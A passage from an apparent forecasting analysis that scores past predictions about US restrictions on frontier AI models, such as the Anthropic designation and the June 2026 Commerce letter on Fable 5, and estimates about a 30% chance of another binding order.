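The organisers gave participants data on 35 past US innovations, including the computer and the atomic bomb, to anchor their estimates. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of earlier advances in AI. Participants' estimates barely changed after the discussion (R² = 0.9 between first and final estimates, where 1 would be a perfect match), which Anderson-Samways and Delaney take as a sign that the uncertainty is hard to resolve.

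The June order does not count for or against these figures. A project qualifies as government-led only if officials decide when development starts and stops and the government ends up acquiring the model, so the power to halt a company's training run would not be enough. The remaining 66% therefore covers both companies that officials leave alone and companies that need permission for every foreign customer. The closest event so far to the 3% scenario was Hegseth's threat in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but he wanted different terms for an existing model and did not carry out the threat.

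### Poor forecasts or the wrong questions

The scores for questions that have ended look excellent. In this table, the last forecast and the outcome are both close to zero for every question.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit Chinese developers' access to US cloud computing before 2025 (Metaculus) | 1%, final | 48 | No | 0.0001 |
| Restrict foreign access to some AI APIs before 2026 (Metaculus) | 22%, December 2024 | 48 | No known act | 0.05 |
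| Same question (Metaculus) | 1.9%, October 2025 | 93 | No known act | 0.0004 |
| New AI export controls, May to December 2025 (RAND) | 55%, May 2025 | – | No | 0.30 |
| Same question (RAND) | 5%, final | – | No | 0.0025 |
| Federal AI statute before 2026 (RAND) | 1%, final | – | No | 0.0001 |
| Broad controls on frontier models by 31 July 2026 (RAND) | 14%, December 2025 | – | No, on the written rules | 0.02 |

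These scores are weak evidence of skill, because someone who answered 2% to every question without reading any news would have scored about as well. The score on the RAND question in the last row also depends heavily on the question's wording. If RAND had counted orders against a single company, the June letter would have resolved the question as yes, and the same 14% forecast would have scored 0.74.

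The wording of the questions was only part of the problem. The 2023 Metaculus question described foreign access to AI services in plain terms, and its forecasters became less worried during 2025. They were right about 2025, but their forecasts gave no sign that they expected a restriction soon after. Question writers focused on rules, statutes and executive orders because they expected a government to act through them, but an is-informed letter requires none of these.

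Predictions are a better test when forecasters choose the topics themselves. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, makes about ten predictions a year and grades them the following year. None of the ten it made in 2025 was that a government would restrict an AI model, according to its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). The closest was that Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and the Supreme Court would strike the order down, which the report graded as partly right.

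Forecasters were surprised, although the low probabilities they gave to laws and general rules were mostly sound. Their main mistake was to treat the chance of new legal powers as a rough guide to the chance of government action, when Commerce already had the power to act in 2018. A forecaster who had listed the officials able to act against a model without Congress, and checked in April 2026 which of them were alarmed by Mythos, would have had good reason to forecast more than the 4% implied by the old rate. Writers of later questions have learned from this. Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives*, which opened after the letter, counts any new binding order against a single American model, even one that officials later withdraw.

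The remaining forecasts can't be scored yet. The question on a safety statute or executive order ends on 31 December 2026, the one on mandated safety checks ends in January 2029, and it may not be possible to score the workshop's forecasts until 2035. The scores for the 2024 forecasts on exports of AI models depend on whether Metaculus counts the abandoned diffusion rule. The 75% forecast for controls on AI software scores 0.06 if it does and 0.56 if it doesn't.

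The June letter may already have settled Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access to some APIs to generative AI* (2024), which runs until the end of 2029. The question had seven forecasters a month after it opened.

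## Forecasts made once the orders had begun

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in March 2026 and the Commerce Department's letter in June gave forecasters real orders to study, with dates, court papers and a named company. Forecasters had to estimate how long each order would last and whether another would follow. Their record was mixed, and some scores depended on one legal detail or a single day.

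### Whether the designation would last until May

Metaculus asked whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May 2026. On 12 March the community prediction was 50%. The Pentagon had designated the company under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a separate court. The answer would be no only if courts blocked both designations or the government withdrew them.

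A simulation published on 12 March put the chance at 43%. It ran the seven weeks to the deadline 200,000 times, with an estimated probability for each step:

- an 83% chance that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco would grant Anthropic relief, partly because she had already ruled for government contractors on a similar legal theory;
- a 45% chance that her order would also cover the section 4713 exclusion, which was before the D.C. Circuit;
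- a 70% chance that the D.C. Circuit would grant relief itself;
- an 85% chance that the government would seek an emergency stay of a ruling against it, and about a 22% chance of its getting one;
- about an 8% chance that the government would withdraw the designation.

The forecast's timing came partly from lawsuits by two companies, Xiaomi and Luokung, that the Pentagon had listed as alleged Chinese military companies. They won injunctions 39 and 62 days after suing, and 1 May was 53 days after Anthropic filed. These precedents are thin, because another 127 listed companies never sued and those that did probably had better cases than the rest.

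An earlier version of the simulation had produced a forecast of 14%. Its author had assumed that either court could rule on both statutes, and correcting that one mistake tripled the forecast.

Metaculus reported in *FutureEval Spring Results* that the question resolved yes. Lin granted an injunction that did not cover section 4713, and the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion. The simulation had assigned this route a 13% probability, more than any other route to yes. Its worst estimate was the 70% for the D.C. Circuit.

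The Brier scores were 0.25 for the community, 0.32 for the corrected simulation and 0.74 for the first version. Only 33% of the yes-or-no questions in the same Metaculus tournament resolved yes, so a forecaster using only that rate would have scored 0.45. The community did better than that, but only as well as a forecaster who said 50%.

The simulation's author also gave a 91% chance that Anthropic would still be blocked in practice on 1 May, whatever the courts decided. The reasoning was that President Trump had separately told agencies to stop using its products, and no contracting officer would want to be the first to defy the White House. This was partly right, as Anthropic stayed shut out of Pentagon contracts. But Lin's injunction also covered Trump's instruction, and by late April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos. The forecast can't be scored because no written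 rule defined "blocked in practice".

### Other forecasts of the Pentagon dispute

A much larger crowd of 579 people forecast the same events with play money on Manifold's *Outcomes of the Anthropic vs. US government feud?*. Around the time of the 24 March court hearing, they gave an 85% chance that a judge would grant an injunction against the designation, a 61% chance that a judge would grant one and other courts would leave it in place for six months, and a 6% chance that the Pentagon would use the Defense Production Act. These forecasts were good, since the injunction came two days after the hearing, no higher court blocked it, and the Pentagon did not use the Act.

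A trader complained that somebody had resolved the market's option on the designation after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's post on X, before any paperwork existed. The organisers then added an option that required formal contracting documents.

Forecasters who expected a political settlement did worse. One forecast, updated on 17 April, gave only a 5% chance that the designation would still stand on 31 May. Its author argued that Trump couldn't risk angering the investors and cloud companies behind Anthropic. Nine days before that update, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion, which was still in force at the end of May. If that exclusion counts as the designation, the forecast scores 0.90.

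In mid-May, traders in Polymarket's *Anthropic’s “supply chain risk” designation removed by...?* (2026) gave the designation a 21% chance of being removed by 31 May. On the facts, that option should have resolved no, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.04. Only $1,748 had been traded on the 31 May option, so the price is weak evidence of what a large crowd believed.

Financial markets treated the designation as a small matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a contract tracking Anthropic's expected value at its stock-market listing. It fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion on the news and returned to $550 billion a day or two later. On Polymarket, the chance of a valuation above $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%.

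A newer forecast looks further ahead. In November, FutureSearch (2026), a company that sells forecasts made with AI, gave an 11% chance that the designation would be formally vacated before 21 May 2027. That requires the section 4713 exclusion to fall and Lin's ruling on the other statute to survive any appeal, which FutureSearch put at about 90%. The implied chance of removing the exclusion is therefore

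0.11 / 0.90 ≈ 12%.

The estimate is low mainly because little time is left. FutureSearch thought it unusually plausible that the full D.C. Circuit would agree to rehear the case, but that would cancel only the September ruling and leave the exclusion in place. The court would still have to take briefs, hear argument and decide within about six months. A settlement could be quicker, but Anthropic has little reason to make large concessions because government contracts bring in less than 2% of its revenue.

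### When Fable 5 would return

Polymarket traders expected the June shutdown to be short. On 15 June, three days after it began, they gave Fable 5 a 59.5% chance of being back for US customers by 22 June and a 78.5% chance by 1 July, according to CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026). A day later, Polymarket's price for 1 July was 67% and Kalshi's price for a return "before July 1" was 58%, according to Briefs' *Traders Bet Anthropic Gets Its AI Model Back By July* (2026).

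Polymarket's otherwise similar contract allowed one more day than Kalshi's, which explains only a little of the nine-point gap. Kalshi's price rose from 58% for 1 July to 74% for 10 July, or less than two points a day, so the rest of the gap came from differences between the two groups of traders.

Prices then swung widely. Polymarket's price for 1 July reached 73% on 18 June, after the talks had restarted, and fell to about 34% by 23 June because the order was still in force (FutureSearch, *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended*, 2026). On the evening of 24 June the price was 65%, up 37 points in a day. By the next evening both exchanges were near 30%.

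Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?*, which tracks Polymarket prices, shows how unreliable some of these numbers were. On 24 June, the 30 June contract stood at 41% and the 1 July contract at 65%, which implied a 24% chance that Fable 5 would return on 1 July itself. The 30 June price was probably out of date, because only about $40 had ever been traded on that contract, compared with $134,000 on the other.

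The limited return of Mythos 5 on 26 June did not settle the Polymarket contracts, which required public access. The next day Axios reported that Fable 5 was on track to return, though the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve. On 30 June Polymarket's price for Fable 5 returning by 3 July was still only about 24%, according to Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?*. The contract's price history began that day, so few people may have traded it. By the afternoon of 1 July the price was 99%.

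Fable 5 returned on 1 July, in time for Polymarket's deadline of 11:59 p.m. Eastern time that day but a day too late for Kalshi's deadline of "before July 1".

| Date | Platform | Forecast | Outcome on the wording | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | Polymarket | 78.5%, by 1 July | Yes | 0.05 |
| 16 June | Polymarket | 67%, by 1 July | Yes | 0.11 |
| 16 June | Kalshi | 58%, before 1 July | No | 0.34 |
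| About 17 June | Kalshi | 75%, before 17 July | Yes | 0.06 |
| 25 June | Polymarket | About 30%, by 1 July | Yes | 0.49 |
| 25 June | Kalshi | About 30%, before 1 July | No | 0.09 |
| 30 June | Polymarket | About 24%, by 3 July | Yes | 0.58 |

On 25 June the two exchanges had the same price, but a single day made one's score more than five times as bad as the other's. Comparing their skill on these contracts would therefore mostly reflect how the contracts were worded. Polymarket's traders also became less accurate as they got more information. They took the lack of a deal by 23 June as a sign of a long shutdown, but the order had only a week left.

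Contracts with later deadlines were less sensitive to the exact day. Around 17 June, Kalshi also showed a 67% chance of a return before 10 July, which scores 0.11.

### FutureSearch's forecast by cause

FutureSearch tried to work out why the government had acted and to forecast the outcome separately under each explanation. Its forecast of 23 June gave these weights:

| Cause | Weight | Median return for Americans | Chance of a quick return with few concessions |
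|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, with security as a pretext | 52% | 9 July | 29% |
| Real worry about foreign access | 30% | 9 July | 26% |
| Honest mistake about the jailbreak | 10% | 3 July | 36% |
| Dangerous capability in anyone's hands | 8% | 18 September | 11% |

The overall chance of any outcome is the average across the causes, weighted by how likely each one is. For a quick return with few concessions,

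0.52 × 29% + 0.30 × 26% + 0.10 × 36% + 0.08 × 11% ≈ 27%.

FutureSearch ranked politics first among the explanations for the order because other companies' models could do what the jailbreak had exposed, but only Anthropic, which was already fighting the government in court, received one. It ranked dangerous capability last because barring foreigners is an odd remedy for a model that would also be dangerous in an American's hands. The ban on foreigners made worry about foreign access more plausible, although the government's refusal to exempt close allies counted against it.

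No official account has settled why the government acted, so the weights FutureSearch gave to the possible causes can't be scored. The weights also mattered less than FutureSearch expected when it wrote that everything depended on the cause. Its median return dates for causes that together had 92% of the weight were within a week of each other, and moving all the weight from politics to foreign access would not have changed the median.

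The overall median forecast was 12 July in the first version on 18 June, 7 July on 20 June and 9 July on 23 June. FutureSearch used two methods to reach the last figure. Building up from the causes gave about 10 July, while asking for a date directly gave 2 July. FutureSearch favoured the first, more elaborate method, but the direct estimate was off by a day.

One reason for the error was that FutureSearch expected Anthropic to restore access for Americans first, using a new privacy policy, due around 8 July, that would let it verify users' nationality and exclude foreigners. Commerce instead lifted the whole order after Anthropic trained a new classifier, so nationality checks were unnecessary.

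In its own review, FutureSearch counted three of its four main forecasts as successes. It described its timing as close, and it correctly predicted that Mythos 5 would return only to vetted organisations and that the two sides would negotiate a compromise. It admitted one clear miss, on foreign access. It had expected international customers to wait months longer than Americans and gave them only about a 5% chance of regaining access by 1 July. They regained it on the same day as everyone else, which gives that forecast a score of 0.90.

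The review somewhat overstates how accurate the forecasts were. On 23 June the median forecast implied another 16 days offline, but the actual wait was eight. The forecast gave a 29% chance of a return for Americans by 1 July, for a Brier score of 0.50, twice as bad as the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have scored. FutureSearch was only partly right about the compromise, because the one it described also included continued limits on foreign access to Fable 5.

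### Whether it would happen again

Forecasts of a second order differed much more than forecasts of when the first would end. On 17 June, with 23 traders, the Manifold market on further export control directives gave a 52% chance that the US government would issue a binding restriction on another American company's model, or on another Anthropic model, before 2027. That month FutureSearch (2026) gave a 12% chance that another leading developer would receive an order like the one against Anthropic by the end of 2026, rising to 20% by mid-2027 and 30% by the end of 2027.

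Much of the gap comes from the wording. Manifold's question counts action against another Anthropic model, which FutureSearch's excludes, though Anthropic was the company most likely to be targeted again. Manifold's also counts a statute, a sanctions measure or a rule that only keeps a model out of China, whereas FutureSearch's requires an order against a deployed model, comparable in kind to the June letter.

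FutureSearch thought the June order was specific to Anthropic, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had agreed to let the government test their models, and the administration reportedly had no plans for similar controls on competitors. An automated trader on Manifold treated the June letter as proof that the government would use this power, and predicted that new export rules would be issued routinely over the rest of the year. It put the chance at 70%.

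That bot's purchase, for 146 units of play money, moved Manifold's price from 50% to about 57%. If one small order can move the price that far, the difference between 52% and, say, 45% means nothing. Traders also lose little by being wrong when they bet play money. These problems alone can't explain a 40-point gap, but the Manifold price deserves much less weight than one from a market where people have staked large sums.

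Three smaller Manifold markets show the same problem. All the prices are from 17 June.

| Question, for 2026 | Chance | Traders | Does a voluntary delay count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government legally requires OpenAI or xAI to restrict a model | 40% | 5 | No |
| OpenAI delays or withdraws a model because of US government demands | 20% | 4 | Yes |
| OpenAI restricts a model to the United States | 24% | 9 | Yes, if the model is US-only |

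The first market, Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, excludes any case where the company could lawfully have refused. The second, Manifold's *Will OpenAI delay OR withdraw a model release*, counts a delay after an informal request. A binding US order to withdraw an OpenAI model would satisfy both, so the first market's 40% is consistent with the second's 20% only if most of the extra risk came from xAI or from foreign governments. That is possible, since the first market counts any government and two had blocked Grok in January, but with four or five traders it's more likely that nobody had compared the two prices.

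Nine days after these prices, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This almost certainly satisfies the second question, in which case the 20% forecast would score 0.64. It doesn't satisfy the first, because no known order bound the company. It also doesn't satisfy Manifold's *Will any OpenAI models be restricted to US in 2026?* (2026), unless the roughly 20 approved companies were all American and officials had chosen them for that reason.

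No known binding order had applied to another American model by 5 December. The closest candidate was an interim rule from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by renting computers abroad. The Manifold question on further directives excludes controls on chips or computing power, so the rule should not settle it. The automated trader correctly expected another export rule but was wrong about what it would cover.

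With 26 days left in the year, both forecasts should have fallen a long way. If the risk had been constant since 17 June, Manifold's 52% would now imply

1 − 0.48^(26/197) ≈ 9%,

and FutureSearch's 12% would imply about 2%. If the year ends without another order, the June forecasts will score 0.27 and 0.01. FutureSearch's low figure will then look much better, though part of its advantage will come from having asked a narrower question.

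FutureSearch also gave about a 27% chance that the government would set up a binding licensing or pre-release testing regime for frontier models by the end of 2026. The review that officials completed in August is still voluntary. The company's longer forecasts remain open, and they imply little change in the risk of an order against another developer. If there is no such order in 2026, they imply about a 9% chance of one in the first half of 2027. If there is still none by then, the chance in the second half is about 12%.

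## Estimating the chance of another order

In June 2026, published forecasts of a second US order ranged from 12% to 52%, partly because the forecast questions differed. Anyone making a new forecast in December 2026 should therefore settle the exact wording of the question before estimating a probability.

### The question and the events it counts

A workable question for the next 12 months is: between 5 December 2026 and 4 December 2027, will the US federal government issue a legally binding act that names a frontier AI model and restricts who may use, buy or receive it? Four rules settle the points that caused arguments over TikTok and Fable 5:

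- A frontier model is one that its developer presents as its most capable, or a version of that model, whether or not it is on sale.
- The act counts even if it covers only foreigners or officials lift it within days.
- A licence requirement counts, but a limit on what public agencies may buy does not.
- An order issued before the deadline counts if it becomes public by 4 March 2028.

The rule on licences matters because the June letter required Anthropic to get licences case by case rather than banning anything outright, according to ifeng's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026).

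The three extra months allow for orders that stay private at first. The first order under the 2018 supply-chain law, against the software company Acronis, took effect on 11 July 2025 and became public 69 days later, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The order against DeepSeek under the same law is dated 24 July 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), and stayed private for 87 days.

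| Past US action | Counts? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on AI model weights, January 2025 | No | Covered a whole class of models |
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, March 2026 | No | Named a company and limited purchasing |
| Letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes | Binding, and named both models |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6, June 2026 | No | Not binding |
| DeepSeek order, July 2026 | No | Limited purchasing |
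| Rule on remote computing, November 2026 | No | Covered chips, not models |

The rule on model weights would have been a weak precedent anyway. Commerce never enforced it, and formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Excluding that rule, there is one known order.

### The rate calculation

Let n be the number of past orders and T the number of months in which they could have come. The chance of at least one order in the next 12 months is then

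1 − (T / (T + 12))^(n + 0.5).

Suppose T is 48 months. An order placed at random in the 60 months made up of the past 48 and the next 12 would have a 48/60, or 0.8, chance of falling in the past 48. The chance of a year without an order is then 0.8^(n + 0.5), where n is the number of orders already seen. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one order in the next year.

The extra half comes from the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption when nothing is known about the rate. Statisticians like it because it is meant to give the same answer however one expresses the unknown quantity. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* discusses this property. The prior also keeps the formula from giving zero probability to something that has never happened. In mid-May 2026, with no orders in the 41 and a half months since ChatGPT's launch, the formula would have given 12%.

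Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derive two similar formulas. The exponent is n + 1 if the forecaster fixed the period independently of the events, and n if the period starts at the first event. With one order in 48 months, these give 36% and 20%, compared with the Jeffreys figure of 28%. They also show that the calculation should not divide time into trials, because the result then depends on the length of a trial. After ten years without an earthquake, Laplace's older rule, which does use trials, gives a 33% chance of one in the next ten years if the decade is a single trial, but 48% if each year is a trial.

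The formula needs no trials, but it does need a starting date, and the answer depends heavily on which one the forecaster picks.

| Start of the count | Months to December 2026 | Chance of an order in the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 | 48 | 28% |
| Trump's return to office, January 2025 | 22.5 | 47% |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 8 | 75% |

Each row is based on the same single order. The long count probably understates the current risk because it includes more than three years in which no model had alarmed officials as Mythos did. The short count has a worse problem, because April 2026 looks like a natural starting point mainly in light of the order that followed nine weeks later, and a period chosen that way was bound to contain an order.

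Sevilla and Erdil similarly say that when a period starts at the first event, that event should not count as evidence about the rate. Their rule doesn't strictly apply here, because Mythos's announcement was not an order, but it shows how much the 75% depends on the choice of start date. Leaving the June letter out of the eight-month count cuts the figure to 37%. They also warn that such rules do badly when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

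The count from January 2025 is easier to defend because the same administration has held the same legal powers throughout. The rate alone therefore suggests a 28% to 47% chance of another order.

If Commerce has sent one more such letter that nobody has disclosed, n increases by one and the 48-month figure rises from 28% to 43%. Counting purchasing bans as well would add at least three events (the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, the DeepSeek clause in the 2026 defence act and the July order) and raise the figure to 63%.

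### The estimate by trigger

A rate doesn't account for why orders happen. Another way to estimate the risk is to guess how likely each type of trigger is in the next 12 months and multiply by the chance that it leads to an order. The percentages in this table are illustrative guesses informed by the few cases on record.

| Trigger | Chance of at least one in 12 months | Chance that it leads to an order | Product |
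|---|---|---|---|
| Capability disclosure | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Cyber incident | 90% | 8% | 7% |
| Geopolitical event | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Conflict between a company and the government | 40% | 10% | 4% |

Adding the products would count a year with two orders twice. The correct step is to multiply the chances that each trigger produces nothing:

1 − (0.81 × 0.93 × 0.94 × 0.96) ≈ 32%.

Officials have faced about five capability disclosures since April 2026: Mythos Preview, the Fable 5 jailbreak, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra's defeat of a hardened test network, and the encryption weaknesses. Only the jailbreak led to a binding order. The table gives a 20% chance of another order over the whole year, because companies now show officials their models before release, and GPT-6 Astra went through that process without an order. A 20% chance for each disclosure would make an order likely in a year with several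 of them.

None of the three serious cyber incidents between July and October led to an order, so that trigger gets only 8%.

A geopolitical event is more likely to affect a Chinese developer, and the most likely measures would not count as another order. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding those firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The listing would have restricted what DeepSeek could buy, but not who could use its models. According to Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models again a month later, after the release of Kimi K3, though downloadable weights would make it hard to enforce.

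The total depends mostly on one guess, the chance that a capability disclosure leads to an order. If that chance is 10%, the total falls to 24%, and if it is 40%, the total rises to 48%. Doubling the chance for conflicts adds only about three percentage points.

The breakdown also depends on what triggered the June letter, which people dispute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported the suspicion that officials "were not that seriously spooked by the model" and were punishing a company they disliked. A forecaster who agrees might halve the 20% for capability disclosures, raise the chance of a conflict to 60%, and raise the chance that a conflict leads to an order to 25%. The total would then be 33%, almost the same as before, but much of the risk would shift from Anthropic's competitors to Anthropic.

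Both methods support an estimate of about 30%. This is near the lower end of the rates because the administration lifted the June order after 18 days and has issued no known order of the same kind since. FutureSearch's June figures imply about 20% for 2027, but they exclude Anthropic.

### Counting informal requests

If requests that keep a model from customers also count, the White House's objection to wider Mythos access in April 2026 and the GPT-5.6 request in June raise n from one to three. The estimate then becomes 54% on the 48-month count and 96% on the eight-month count. The three restrictions are hardly independent, since they came within two months and all concerned Mythos-level hacking ability. The formula treats them as independent, so the 96% in particular is not credible.

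The breakdown by trigger changes by about as much when requests are counted along with orders. Suppose the chance of either a request or an order is 45% from a capability disclosure, 20% from a cyber incident and 15% from each of the other two triggers. These figures are also illustrative, and they give a total of about 60%, twice the estimate for binding orders alone. A forecasting question that counts requests is less likely than that to resolve yes, because a company may not disclose a request, or may hold a model back before officials ask.

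### What should change the estimate

Each figure in the table below is a judgment about where the 30% should go after one observation, with everything else unchanged.

| Observation | New estimate | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A company publicly refuses an official request about a named model | 65% | Orders followed every known refusal |
| Government testers confirm a universal jailbreak of a model on sale | 45% | A stronger version of the June trigger |
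| A statute gives the president a temporary power to restrict a model | 45% | Officials would have an undisputed tool |
| A statute gives Commerce power over remote access | 40% | Removes the main legal doubt about the June letter |
| The European Commission first uses Article 93 to restrict a model | 35% | Publicises a danger, but gives US officials no new power |
| The government publishes clear standards for its review | 25% | Companies can meet the standards before release |
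| A court rules that using a hosted model is not an export | 20% | Takes away the quickest tool |
| A statute requires a court to find an imminent catastrophic risk and closes the export-control route | 10% | Makes a sudden order very difficult |

A refusal should raise the estimated chance of an order the most, but not close to 100%. Two of the four known refusals were in Italy and Malaysia, and a third led the Pentagon to impose a purchasing ban, which this question would not count. Any order would probably come soon after a refusal. The Pentagon acted a day after Amodei's, so a forecaster should remove most of the increase if a month passes without an order.

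A court ruling against Commerce would reduce the chance of another order less than one might expect, because officials could still threaten to use the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth did in February. The only known lawsuit over the June letter challenges controls that no longer exist, so any ruling may come too late to affect the year's forecast. A ruling in Commerce's favour would raise the chance by perhaps five percentage points.

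A new statute could raise or lower the chance of another order, depending on its contents, so a forecaster who learns only that Congress has passed "an AI safety law" shouldn't change their estimate much.

Restricting an American model in Europe might push the Trump administration to defend the company, which is partly why the increase for Article 93 is so small. If the Commission acted against a Chinese model, the estimate should hardly change.

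Forecasters should also watch the Treasury. BIS described its November rule on remote computing as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury also led the response to Mythos, so alarm among its officials may be an earlier sign of another order than anything Commerce publishes.

The chance of another order also falls as time passes without one. If the risk is constant and the first six months pass without an order, the chance of one in the remaining six is about 16%. A new 12-month forecast made at that point would start from a rate of 26% if counted from ChatGPT's launch, down from 28% today, and 60% if counted from Mythos Preview, down from 75%. The gap between the two rates therefore narrows slowly as months pass without an order.

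### Objections to the estimate

One order is very little evidence. On the 48-month count, the formula gives a 90% range of about 4% to 62% for the underlying yearly risk, and 28% is only the average over all the rates that fit the record. Forecasts of 15% and 50% are both consistent with the data. The cases do rule out the extremes, since 1% is hard to reconcile with the June order and 95% with five months in which several alarms led to no known order.

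The formula also assumes a constant risk, although conditions have changed a good deal since June. Models are more capable, officials have already used the export-control power, and a Democratic Congress will question them about it. But the government now has a voluntary review, and it has learned that sudden restrictions have drawbacks. An article in War on the Rocks argued that every unpredictable pause pushes developers and governments towards cheap Chinese models that are nearly as good. A forecaster can account for a change in risk by adjusting T, which is more honest than picking a starting date that gives the preferred answer. If the forecaster thinks the risk has doubled, halving T from 48 to 24 raises the estimate from 28% to 46%. If the forecaster thinks it has halved, doubling T lowers the estimate to 16%.

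The hardest objection is that the companies can respond to forecasts. If Anthropic and OpenAI believe that another order is fairly likely, they will show their models to officials earlier and limit releases before anyone asks, and the order may never come. There is already some evidence of this. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, by hightechir, points out that the review's benchmark is classified, so a developer has to approach officials to find out whether its model is covered. The newsletter also cites a Council on Foreign Relations assessment that the laboratories will probably take part, "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later".

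A 30% forecast could therefore help prevent an order, and a year without one would not show that the government had stopped influencing releases. The best safeguard is to estimate both the chance of a binding order and the chance of any restriction, including one made by informal request. If the first falls while the second stays near 60%, companies are probably accepting restrictions before they are ordered to. If both fall, officials have probably become less worried.
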